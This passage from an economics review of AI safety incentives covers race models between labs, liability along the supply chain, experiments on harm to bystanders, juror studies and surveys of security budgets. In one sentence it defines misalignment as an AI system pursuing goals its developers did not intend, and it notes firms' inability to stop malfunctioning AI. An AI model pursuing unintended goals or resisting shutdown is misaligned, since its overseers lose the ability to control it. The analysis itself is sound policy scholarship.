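*Racing to the precipice* also finds that information about capability reduces safety. In this example, two teams that knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, would each choose a safety level of 50%, compared with an average of 33% when they know both capabilities. A team that knows its lead is tiny has to cut safety almost to zero to keep it. This weighs against proposals that developers should tell each other more about their progress, although the model leaves out what they might learn from each other about safety.

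A disaster harms every team in this race, whoever causes it, but each team still cuts safety because much of the benefit of being careful goes to its rivals. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, a disaster harms only the developer that cut corners, so developers have more reason to be careful. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that shared ruin will not stop a race unless each developer has to bear the loss, and derives the level of private liability at which waiting becomes worthwhile again. A judgment-proof developer might be unable to pay that much.

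In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms have limited budgets instead of fixed capabilities. Each firm divides its budget between speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

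When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. As an invented example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. The winner can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, but a firm that stays out while a rival wins can expect −0.6 × 10 = −6. As Dziuda put it in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

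Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. They make AGI more dangerous in a crowded field but can make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm can do more safety work alongside its work on speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

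In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to want rules. A firm that slows down alone risks losing the prize, but a rule that slows every firm lowers the risk of catastrophe without changing the odds of winning much. A developer that calls for regulation may therefore be acting from self-interest, even if the rule would cost it money. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that one firm's credible commitment to caution can also help, because its rivals respond by slowing down.

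### How much of the race comes from the prize

A developer in a race has reason to go too fast both because it wants the prize and because it ignores the danger to others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much each motive contributes to the excess speed. In his model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making their models more capable. A slower pace leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous models arrive. A catastrophe at one lab would destroy the value of all three, but each lab considers only its own potential loss.

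In Gan's model, racing labs pass through the critical period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend that period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that pace. The model therefore estimates how strongly labs would have to want the prize to behave this way, and isn't evidence that real labs do.

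If Gan removes the contest first, more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk disappears. The order matters because a lab that ignores most of the danger also responds more strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap and the ignored danger for 35%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44% and the ignored danger's share rises to 56%. Making labs bear more of the harm would help in both cases, but a good part of the race would remain.

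Safety spending alone leaves most of the risk in place. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6% if the race continues. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan expects little slowing from it because it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partway to that pace.

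Publishing everything would work better in the model. If every lab released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. The labs would then choose the coordinated pace without being told to. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

Even the coordinated pace is best only for the labs. Gan's calculation excludes benefits to consumers and any losses to people outside the industry. If a catastrophe would harm the public far more than the labs, a pace that suited all three labs could still be too fast.

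Under some conditions, competitors can slow down without a rule requiring it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each pause or advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. In one equilibrium, equally advanced firms pause if they are only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, and race if they are far ahead. Racing remains possible even when safety research progresses almost as quickly as the firms can. A high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, according to Gan's account of the model, but slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

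Competition can also make firms release products too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can release a product now or spend another period testing it in private. An early release wins customers, but it also reveals whether the product is safe. If the two products are built in similar ways, the rival learns about its own product without having to release it. When private tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to go first, even if their joint profits would be higher with both releasing at once. When private tests are reliable, a firm has less to learn from its rival's release, and both may release too early for fear of losing customers.

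Choi and his co-authors also qualify the idea that a firm should pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose there is only one firm, and its customers gain $2 for every $1 it earns. The firm receives a third of the benefit, so if it paid for all the harm, it would wait too long to release. In their model, it chooses the best release date for society if it pays for a third of the harm. With two firms, paying for a third is not enough, because each still wants to release before the other.

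### Safety along the supply chain

Competition among deployers can raise safety spending. In Tsoy's model, the developer first chooses how much safety training to give its AI model. The companies then bargain over access fees, and each deployer can add its own training before competing for customers.

A deployer that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Much of this gain is only a transfer within the industry. With five deployers selling moderately similar products, a cut in one deployer's costs can be worth 2.3 times as much to that deployer as to the industry. The deployer then aims for about 50% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profits. This is still less than the best amount when customers' gains from cheaper products are also counted. These figures, and the next ones, come from putting plausible values into Tsoy's formulas.

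The developer, by contrast, trains too little, because its fees capture only part of what its training is worth to the deployers. Suppose it gets half of that value and has to quadruple its training data to double the protection. As long as the deployers do some training themselves, the developer then does roughly a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profits. Together, the deployers would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately.

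In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for deployers never lowers safety, although a very strict one could drive companies out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a different conclusion in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which models one developer and one or more deployers.

A simplified version with a single deployer shows why. Suppose each unit of safety brings in $1 million of revenue, which the developer and the deployer split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company $*x*² million. Without regulation, each adds a quarter of a unit, for a total of 0.5, and each earns $187,500. Now suppose the government requires the deployer's product to have at least 0.45 units of safety. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the deployer must then supply the whole 0.45. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45 units, the developer's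 profit rises to $225,000, and the deployer's falls to $22,500.

The effect disappears if the government sets well-chosen minimums for both companies. If the developer must supply at least 0.3 units and the finished product must reach 0.6, each company earns $210,000 and the product is safer. Neither would have spent that much voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its extra effort but receives half the revenue.

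Laufer and his co-authors find a backfire and Tsoy does not because Tsoy makes two different assumptions, either of which is enough to prevent it. In the Laufer example, each additional unit of safety costs the deployer more than the last, so without a law it will not make up for everything the developer leaves undone. In Tsoy's model, each additional piece of training data costs the same, so the deployer tops up to the same total whatever the developer does, and a legal minimum below that total changes nothing. The developer in the Laufer example also receives a fixed share of revenue and bears none of the cost of the work it leaves to the deployer, whereas in Tsoy's model a deployer with more work to do bargains for a lower fee.

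Constant costs are a reasonable assumption for mistakes that a deployer can correct with more examples, such as a travel chatbot's bad advice about refunds. The assumption fits less well when the fault lies deep in the AI model and the deployer cannot retrain it, so the warning about weak rules for deployers deserves more weight in those cases. In both economic models, though, safety brings in revenue or saves the deployers money, so the developer has no reason to prevent a fraud against strangers if the fraud costs the deployer nothing and its customers don't mind.

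## Laboratory experiments on harm to third parties

Economic models of safety spending usually assume that a firm cares only about its profit, and that its customers don't mind what happens to strangers. Economists test these assumptions by giving people real money and a chance to earn more at someone else's expense. Researchers have also asked ordinary citizens to act as jurors and decide how heavily to punish a company for a safety decision.

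### Markets with a bystander

In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which firms could make a product by a cheap method that took money from a bystander or a more expensive one that prevented the harm. If everybody had cared only about their own earnings, no firm would have used the expensive method and no consumer would have paid extra for it. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers persistently avoided the harm, and the harmless product sold at a higher price. In Shavell's models, by contrast, customers pay extra only for their own safety, so prices don't reward firms for protecting bystanders.

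Weber, Bartling and Yao (2014) found that harmful production in a market was significantly more common among Chinese participants than Swiss ones, although outside a market the two groups showed the same concern for others. In both countries, consumers showed less concern than people making a comparable choice alone, but the difference was much smaller in Switzerland. Bartling, Valero and Weber found that consumers bought a larger share of harmless products when their incomes rose.

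Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran a harsher test in 2013, in which people could let a mouse die for money. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes three versions. In the first, 124 people decided alone, and 46% accepted €10 or less to let a mouse die. In the second, a seller looked after a mouse and a buyer had up to €20 to offer for it. If they agreed on a price, the mouse died and the buyer kept the rest of the money. In this version, 72% of sellers agreed to trade. In the third, nine sellers and seven buyers could all trade with one another, and 76% of sellers accepted €10 or less.

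The market may not explain the whole difference. A trade requires two willing people, who can share the blame, and sellers had several rounds in which to give in. Because there were more sellers than buyers, a seller could also reason that a buyer he turned away would trade with another seller, whose mouse would die instead. An AI developer can make a similar excuse if it expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model.

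Even a little concern for outsiders could change a firm's decisions. In the earlier example, a manager who gave outsiders' losses one-eighth as much weight as the firm's own would buy the fraud filter.

It is hard to say whether managers give third parties that much weight. The mouse sellers gave up a few euros of their own and knew exactly what would die. A manager spends investors' money, answers to a board, and may have only a rough idea of who would be hurt. A scrupulous minority of firms may also achieve little when safety depends on the firm that does least.

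### Liability with real payments

Liability gives people a financial reason to be careful, in addition to any concern they feel for others. Kornhauser and Schotter tested the two main liability rules in 1990, with participants who chose how much to spend on avoiding an accident. Under negligence, participants tended to settle on the legal standard when it was set at the best level of care, as theory predicts. Under strict liability, which in theory should have had the same result, they took too much care at first and too little by the end.

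Angelova and three co-authors (2014) studied accidents that harm third parties, including cases in which the firm could not pay for all the damage. Strict liability and negligence worked about equally well, and both led to more safety spending than no liability. But liability made less difference than the theory predicted. As in the market experiments, participants were less selfish than assumed, and those who would have owed nothing still spent far more on safety than a pure profit-seeker would have.

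Participants in that experiment invested about as much when they could not cover the full damage as when they could. The model behind the experiment predicted no difference in the cases tested, so the result does not contradict Shavell's argument about judgment-proof firms. A company facing damage many times its total worth is in a different position from these participants.

### Groups that share a risk

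In interdependent-security games, participants protect themselves and one another instead of an outsider. The games test whether all participants invest in safety when the group would be better off if they did.

Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, recruited 95 students at the University of Colorado. In the basic game, seven players each started a round with 30 cents and could lose 24. Each player could pay 4 cents to reduce their own risk and everyone else's. The table shows how the value of protection depended on the other six players.

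| Other players who protect themselves | Chance of loss without protection | Chance of loss with protection | Expected saving from protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 38% | 0.5 cents |
| 3 | 34% | 23% | 2.6 cents |
| 5 | 30% | 13% | 4.1 cents |
| 6 | 28% | 8% | 4.8 cents |

Protection was worth its price only if at least five others also bought it. A player could expect to keep 24.1 cents if everyone bought protection and 20.4 cents if nobody did. Both outcomes are equilibria, but groups reached either one in only about 3% of the early rounds. Usually only some players bought protection, and further practice barely helped groups reach an equilibrium.

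Players reacted more to luck than to strategy. Those who had gone without protection were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it just after a loss, but no more likely to buy it after a round in which it would have been the better choice. Kunreuther and his co-authors also found that people in a two-person prisoner's dilemma cooperated less when losses were a matter of chance, partly because they responded to whether they had just suffered one. Firms that behaved like this would spend on safety after an accident and let the spending lapse in quiet years, which is a poor way to prevent a rare disaster.

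Shafran also tested two subsidies. Halving the price of protection to 2 cents raised the share of players who bought it by about 26 percentage points. The other subsidy treated two of the seven places as protected for free, leaving five real players. They were only about 6 points more likely to buy protection than players in the basic game, and a more cautious analysis could not distinguish that increase from chance. This was a weak test of Kunreuther and Heal's idea that a few protected firms can lead the rest to protect themselves, because protection was still worth buying for each real player only if at least three of the other four bought it. At the full price, the organiser would have had to protect five players to make protection worthwhile for the last two regardless of what they expected of each other.

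The order of moves also matters. Hess, Holt and Smith (2007) found in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* that groups often failed to coordinate when everyone decided at once. They did better when players could choose when to move, so that some could see what others had done. A developer that visibly installs a safeguard before its rivals decide might therefore encourage them to follow. Players also invested more often when each could prevent the largest single threat they faced.

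The students earned an average of $9.07 for half an hour. Firms have far more at stake and can negotiate, sign contracts and hire analysts. The games still cast doubt on the assumption that firms will reach the better equilibrium just because it exists.

### Jurors and the written calculation

American juries can award punitive damages, which punish the defendant, in addition to damages that compensate the victim. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked whether a company risks a harsher punishment by weighing the costs and benefits of a safety measure. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service took part. In the scenarios, a carmaker knew that a faulty electrical system caused ten burn deaths a year and had decided not to change the design. Only some versions mentioned a cost-benefit analysis.

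*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003), a review of a book that includes the study, reports that the median punitive award was ten times higher when the company had done an analysis. The geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to a few enormous awards, was only one and a half times higher, and the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study is therefore better evidence that an analysis fails to protect a company than that it increases the punishment.

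Viscusi also varied the value that the company placed on a life. One value, $800,000, came from average compensation awards, so it roughly measured what a death would cost the company in court. The other, about $4 million, came from the government's road safety agency and was the kind of figure that measures how much people value a lower risk of dying. To illustrate this kind of figure, Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, describes workers who each receive $910 a year for accepting a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Together, 10,000 such workers receive $9.1 million for one expected death.

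The mock jurors punished a company more when it used the government's figure, which is closer to the social loss, than when it used the lower figure. The median award was nearly three times higher, and the geometric mean was 20% higher. Viscusi suggests that the jurors took the company's number as a starting point for their own. They did not punish a company more for refusing a remedy that would have cost $1 million per life saved than for refusing one that would have cost $4 million.

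In another of Viscusi's experiments, an airline declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. The expected loss from an accident was $1,500 in every version. One version had a 1-in-10 chance of $15,000 in property damage, and another had a 1-in-a-million chance of a crash that would kill 290 people and cost $1.5 billion. The repair cost more than the expected loss, even with the passengers' losses counted in full, yet 84% of participants voted for punitive damages. In versions where people had died, at least 95% did. About 30% of roughly 90 judges also voted to punish the airline.

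Feigenson doubts that these participants were simply mistaken. They may have believed that a company should take any reasonably practicable precaution, even one that costs slightly more than it saves. A firm that expected juries to think this way could face a private loss larger than the social loss, and might spend more on preventing a fatal accident than a cost-benefit analysis would justify.

Shavell's remedy for harms that are hard to trace is to raise damages. To test it, Viscusi gave mock jurors instructions that Shavell had helped to write, including a table of multipliers. Most participants worked out the wrong figure (78%) or gave none (7%). When only 1% of such harms would lead to a payment, the correct punitive damages under the table were 99 times the compensation, but participants used a multiple of less than two. Feigenson blames the complexity of the instructions, but in a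 simpler experiment without the table, awards also failed to rise when the harm was harder to detect. Juries may therefore punish a spectacular accident heavily and still do too little about the many small, hard-to-trace harms that AI systems can cause.

Viscusi argues that hindsight partly explains why companies that had done an analysis were punished, since jurors see an identifiable victim and a cheap repair that was never made. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, points out that every participant knew about the deaths, so hindsight in the usual sense does not explain why the analysis made a difference. People may object to trading lives for money, and if so, a better calculation would not persuade them.

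The size of the effect in real trials is uncertain. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, notes that Exxon paid for much of the research programme and cited the results in its own litigation. He also objects that the scenarios were very short and left out the arguments a defendant would make in court. Real punitive awards are uncommon. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year between 1989 and 1998, and only about 7% of those awards concerned defective products. However, related experiments found that discussion among jurors raised awards, so people deciding alone do not necessarily react more strongly than a jury would.

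Even a small chance of an enormous jury award can affect what a company writes down. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, argues that a company with a risk analysis on file will appear to have knowingly endangered people. He believes that large verdicts against such companies led American carmakers to give up systematic safety analysis. His evidence includes General Motors' 315-page report on its faulty ignition switches, which mentions no such analysis. That fits his explanation, but a company could also neglect safety analysis for reasons other than fear of juries.

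This fear works against the concern for strangers that many people show in market experiments. A safety team asking its board to spend money on protecting outsiders needs an estimate of how much those outsiders could lose. If the board rejects the proposal and someone is then hurt, the victim's lawyer can show the jury that estimate. The team may therefore leave out the numbers or not make the proposal.

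The carmaker in Viscusi's experiment knew about the defect in every version, so the experiment does not show whether a company would do better by never looking for defects. This question matters for AI developers because testing a model for dangerous abilities produces evidence of the danger, even if nobody assigns that danger a monetary value. Viscusi recommends legal protection for companies' risk analyses. Explaining the analyses better in court might also help, because Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, found that awards varied with how the analysis was presented at trial.

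## Surveys of how companies set security and AI safety budgets

Economic models assume that a firm compares the cost of a safety measure with the loss it would prevent. When researchers have asked security managers how they set their budgets, few could show them such a comparison. Most firms follow simpler rules, such as doing what regulators require or repeating last year's budget. Some of these rules can lead a firm to protect outsiders even if it has not estimated what they could lose.

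### Whether firms calculate returns

Gallaher, Rowe and colleagues (2006), in *Economic Analysis of Cyber Security*, interviewed 36 American organisations, including financial firms, health care providers, manufacturers, universities and small businesses. Most said they calculated a return on investment or something similar before buying security measures, but few could give details. One university had compared the price of an automatic password-reset system with the staff time it saved by halving telephone calls. No organisation gave an example of estimating the probability of an attack or the expected damage, both of which the ROSI formula requires. Two said they were working on such estimates but would not describe them.

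Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, mostly heads of information security at large organisations, for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*. They found that calculated returns very rarely guided decisions. One executive avoided telling his board that there was a 20% chance of a $20 million breach within five years, because he thought it would not persuade them. Another, in health care, called return on investment a fallacy in security, which he considered a necessary business expense. A minority, most often in finance, still had to express their budget requests as returns.

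Both samples are too small to show how common the practice is. IBM sponsored the second study and found most of its participants. The interviews do show that a firm may say it calculates returns even though it does not estimate the losses a measure would prevent.

A firm may think mainly about its own losses even if it doesn't calculate them. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) interviewed eight security executives from telecommunications, power and financial companies for *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*. They mostly described risk as an expected loss, though not necessarily in mathematical terms. One executive said his firm asked whether a purchase would make breaches less likely, improve compliance or fix a problem that the auditors had found.

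### The rules firms use instead

Regulation was the strongest motive for security spending in Gallaher and colleagues' 2005 interviews. On average, organisations attributed 30% of their motivation to regulation, 19% to the knowledge of their own IT staff and 16% to clients' demands. Audits accounted for 12%, events in the news for 8% and the organisation's own breaches for 7%.

A regulation can protect outsiders even if nobody at the firm estimates their losses, because the government has already decided which harms to prevent. But a firm that aims only to comply will do no more than the law requires. Five of the executives in Moore and colleagues' study felt that senior management gave them too little support. Their firms had no recent security problems and saw no need to exceed the legal requirements.

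Clients can also impose requirements. Organisations in the 2005 study most often mentioned Visa, the payment card company, and some clients insisted on regular audits. Such demands make a firm take account of losses that its clients care about, so they protect bystanders only if the clients have some reason to care about bystanders too.

The executives in Moore's study most often set priorities using industry checklists and formal frameworks. A standards body can write a checklist that takes harm to outsiders into account, and NIST's AI guidance lists society and the environment among the things an AI system can harm. A firm that adopted every item on such a list might take measures that its own losses would not justify.

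However, firms often adapt the lists. At one health care company, the head of security used an outside audit to compile a register of risks. He rated a risk as high if it would substantially impair the company's ability to meet its objectives, and planned his projects around the top 20. Harm to outsiders would rank high only if it threatened those objectives. At another organisation, managers often skipped the ten highest risks in their framework and worked on the eleventh, which they believed was the most important. A checklist written to protect outsiders may therefore have little effect on spending, because managers choose which items to fund.

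An estimate of a firm's return on security spending excludes outsiders' losses unless somebody adds them or makes the firm pay for them. One retail executive made such an estimate. His company held tens of thousands of payment card records, and their exposure could lead to a $2 million fine as well as the cost of dealing with the breach. It also held hundreds of thousands of other personal records, so he treated their loss as a top threat. Customers' losses affected his estimate only through what the company would have to pay. He could have added the losses customers would bear themselves, but the result would no longer have been the company's return, and a finance director could reasonably have objected.

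Few of Moore's executives said they set priorities by copying their peers. But nearly all of those in the United States belonged to a group of fellow security chiefs, and many valued its advice on products. Executives may also prefer the term "best practice" to "what everyone else does", even when the two are much the same. A firm that copies others also copies how much they care about outsiders. Copying can therefore keep a whole industry careless, or spread better habits if a few respected firms adopt them first.

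Slightly more than a third of Gallaher's organisations also based their security budget mainly on the previous year's. Security averaged 5.7% of the IT budget, ranging from 3.3% at financial firms and universities to 10.1% at small businesses. A company with a $20 million IT budget that kept to the average would have about $1.1 million for security. That would not pay for the $2 million fraud filter in the earlier example, whether a fraud would cost outsiders $4 million or $400 million. When a firm follows the previous year's budget, outsiders' losses affect its spending only if they influenced the original budget or are serious enough to make managers depart from it.

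A breach, at the firm itself or elsewhere, can lead management to spend more on security. In Moore's study, 88% of participants said their security budgets had grown, and most attributed management's support to well-publicised breaches, such as the one at the health insurer Anthem. Nearly all of the eight executives in the study by Gordon and colleagues said that security teams commonly received a large amount of extra money after a breach at their own firm. *Inexpert Supervision*, an interview study of company boards, found that directors without security expertise often ask whether an attack in the news could happen to them.

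Gordon and colleagues also studied four companies that had suffered major breaches: Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. They concluded that firms sharply increase security spending after a major breach, even though the breach usually does little lasting financial damage. One reason may be that executives fear for their jobs, since major breaches often lead to changes in senior management.

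Reacting to incidents can lead a firm to respond to harm suffered by outsiders, but only if its managers hear about the harm and connect it with their own business. This approach also fails for a disaster that has never happened before.

### Whether managers consider outsiders' losses

Gordon and colleagues concluded from their eight interviews that firms give little or no consideration to losses that fall entirely on others. They then sent about 2,000 questionnaires to finance and information chiefs at roughly 1,600 organisations and received 171 usable replies, a response rate of about 10%. One question asked whether the respondent's organisation considered costs to other organisations that did not affect its own. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average answer was 3.5.

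Gordon and colleagues call this result neutral, but the midpoint of the scale is 4, so respondents leaned slightly towards disagreement. Larger firms gave higher but still low scores. If every firm ignored losses to outsiders and every respondent said so plainly, the average would be close to 1. The survey is therefore better evidence that firms often neglect external losses than that they almost always do.

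Even the weaker claim is hard to establish from one average. The same average could come from firms that all give outsiders a little thought, or from a mix of firms that care a great deal and firms that don't care at all. A manager could also "consider" a supplier's losses without changing what he buys. The question covered only other organisations, not customers or bystanders. The true figure may also be lower, because few people like to admit ignoring harm to others.

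In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, firms devoted a larger share of their IT budgets to security if they regarded it as an important part of their financial controls, had suffered a major breach, carried cyber insurance or hoped that good security would give them a competitive advantage. Larger firms devoted a smaller share. The listed predictors do not include concern for other organisations' losses.

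Firms seeking a competitive advantage could still benefit outsiders if customers preferred firms that protected outsiders. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025), in *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States and found that they increasingly recognized security as a source of such an advantage.

### What managers say and what moves them

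Stated motives can be a poor guide to what would change a firm's spending. Respondents to the questionnaire said that grants, tax incentives and shared costs would do the most to increase their security spending. Almost all of the eight executives opposed further regulation, yet regulation was the strongest motive in Gallaher's interviews. Managers have a reason to say that subsidies they want would work and that regulation they dislike would not. Finance chiefs expected less from the proposed incentives than other respondents did, so the results also depend on whom the researchers ask.

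Security chiefs also have an interest in larger budgets. Slightly more than half of the executives in Moore's study thought their own organisations spent too little. When asked about their peers, 64% said they spent too little and 7% said they spent about the right amount. The executives may have been right, but they could not see their peers' accounts, and it is flattering to believe that others are careless. Even an accurate answer would not show whether a firm was spending too little to protect itself or too little to protect everyone.

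Surveys are also hard to compare. RAND's *Cybersecurity Economic Issues* reports that surveys use different definitions of an attack or incident, rely on respondents' perceptions instead of consistent records, and often don't make clear which population they describe. Gordon's survey had a 10% response rate, so its sample may contain unusually many firms that already took security seriously.

### Companies that use AI

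Recent research on AI has focused more on which risks companies recognise than on how they set budgets. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 large listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. The sample was the world's 100 largest companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Of the largest 100, 32% acknowledged none of the risks, compared with an estimated 62% (±8 percentage points) of the largest 1,000.

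Five risks made up more than half of the acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Most of these can cost a company money through lawsuits, fines or attacks on its own systems. Almost no company acknowledged the risks from concentration of power, dangerous AI capabilities or a race to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Experts rated these three among the most severe risks, and much of the harm from them would fall on people outside the company.

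One would expect this pattern if companies attended mainly to their private losses. But discrimination and privacy are also older and more familiar subjects, and companies write annual reports largely for investors, who want to know what could reduce the value of their shares.

A comparison with the expert ratings gives a somewhat better test. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their sector vulnerable to it, but not if experts considered companies in their role responsible for dealing with it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The sample left out several leading developers because their shares were not publicly traded when Saeri and colleagues drew it.

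Even companies in extremely vulnerable sectors usually didn't acknowledge the risk, so indifference to outsiders can't be the only reason for their silence. Acknowledging a risk doesn't show that a company has spent anything on it, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which examines annual reports, has a stricter category for companies that describe a specific risk and a concrete response, such as a sum of money or a deadline. This is closer to evidence of spending, but it still relies on the company's own account.

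Ludovic Subran, chief economist at the insurer Allianz, said in an Allianz Commercial article (2026) that companies increasingly see AI as both a strategic opportunity and a source of operational, legal and reputational risk. Those are mostly risks to the company itself, and he did not say how much weight companies give to harm suffered by others. As an insurer, Allianz also has a commercial interest in companies worrying about these risks.

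Firms also neglect measures that would protect themselves. A 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, found that most European organisations could not quickly stop a malfunctioning AI system, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026). A faulty system can disrupt the business that uses it, so even a company that cared nothing for outsiders would have some reason to install an off switch. Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause others might not be enough if they already overlook harm to themselves.

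In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of AI safety and ethics work inside companies. They found that awareness had grown and more companies used toolkits and guidelines, but staff often lacked training, expertise and organisational support. Like security chiefs, these employees have a reason to say that their work needs more support. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so the evidence shows what staff complain about much better than it shows what would increase a budget. Deng and colleagues suggest that governments use the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build up this work before the rules take effect.

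## Statistical studies of firms made to pay for more of the harm

What firms do when their share of the harm changes is better evidence than what managers say about harm to outsiders in interviews and questionnaires. Economists have measured what happened after US states required companies to tell people about stolen data, after Texas required oil producers to post bonds against the damage they might leave behind, and after the Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for their subsidiaries' pollution. How much a change can achieve depends partly on how much of the loss firms already bore, and the best figures on that come from data breaches.

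### What a breach costs the firm

*Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (RAND, 2016) summarises a study by RAND policy researcher Sasha Romanosky. Romanosky found that a typical breach cost the company about $200,000, and that most cyber incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue. Romanosky said a breach may be bad for the victims but "doesn't change the behavior or strategy of a company".

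The typical company spent about $200,000 a year on information security, roughly what one such breach cost. Under the 37% rule, a firm certain to suffer one such breach a year should spend at most $74,000 on preventing it. Security budgets therefore seemed higher than firms' own losses justified, unless firms were guarding against several incidents a year or a rare, much more expensive one.

Breaches have become more expensive since then. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on public records of more than 150,000 incidents, puts the median loss at almost $3 million, up from $190,000 about 15 years earlier. Losses have grown eightfold as a share of revenue. A typical firm's chance of at least one incident in a year has risen from 2.5% to 9.3%. Multiplying that chance by the median loss gives about $280,000 a year now, compared with less than $5,000 in 2008.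 The true expected loss is higher, because a few incidents cost far more than the median. Even a firm that cared nothing for outsiders would have much more reason to prevent breaches than it had in 2008.

Insurance claims suggest smaller losses than the public records that Cyentia Institute uses. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), which covers 2020 to 2024, an incident cost firms with revenues below $2 billion an average of $325,000, or about 0.3% of their average revenue of $108 million. For larger firms, the average was $11.9 million, or 0.1% of their average revenue of $12.5 billion. Small losses are often missing from the public records, which may explain much of the difference. Insurers see more of the small losses but count only what a policy could cover. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), for example, adds up what insurers have paid to policyholders or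 set aside for them. Both kinds of record leave out external losses.

A breach usually has little long-term effect on a company's share price, according to a report on Romanosky's research that Schneier (2016) quotes in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*. Investors try to anticipate lost profits, so a fall in the share price could reveal costs missing from the accounts, such as lost trust. Schneier concludes that breaches are cheap for companies partly because other people bear much of the cost, which he regards as a market failure for governments to correct.

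Equifax, an American credit bureau, paid far more than most firms do after a data breach. In 2017, hackers took personal data on about 147 million people from its systems. In 2019, it agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission, another federal agency and the states. That was roughly a fifth of its yearly revenue, and Equifax also had its own legal and technical costs. At most $425 million of the settlement was for consumers, or less than $3 for each person exposed. At the settlement's rate of $25 an hour for victims' time, that would have covered about seven minutes each.

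Nobody knows how much the victims of the Equifax breach lost. In 2020, American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. If the thieves wanted the data for espionage, few of the 147 million victims may have suffered fraud, and the main loss may be to national security, which consumers cannot claim for. Equifax's bill was very large for a breach, but it may have been more or less than the harm to consumers.

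The firm is not always the best party to prevent a loss, even when outsiders bear most of it. Romanosky (2019), in *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?*, objects that the usual case for more corporate spending leaves out consumers, who can also take precautions. A person can freeze her credit file at little cost to stop a thief from borrowing in her name, but she has no particular reason to do so until someone tells her that her data has been stolen.

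### Telling people about stolen data

By about 2022, every US state had a law requiring firms to notify people whose data might have been exposed. Such a law could reduce harm in two ways. People who are notified can protect themselves, and firms have more reason to prevent breaches because having to notify people is embarrassing.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares states that already had such a law with states that did not, which was possible because states adopted the laws at different times. It measures identity theft by consumers' reports to the FTC and finds that the laws reduced theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Identity theft cost American companies and consumers $56 billion in 2005, and breaches caused up to 35% of the cases with a known origin. If breaches also accounted for 35% of the cost,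 a 6.1% reduction would have saved about $1.2 billion a year.

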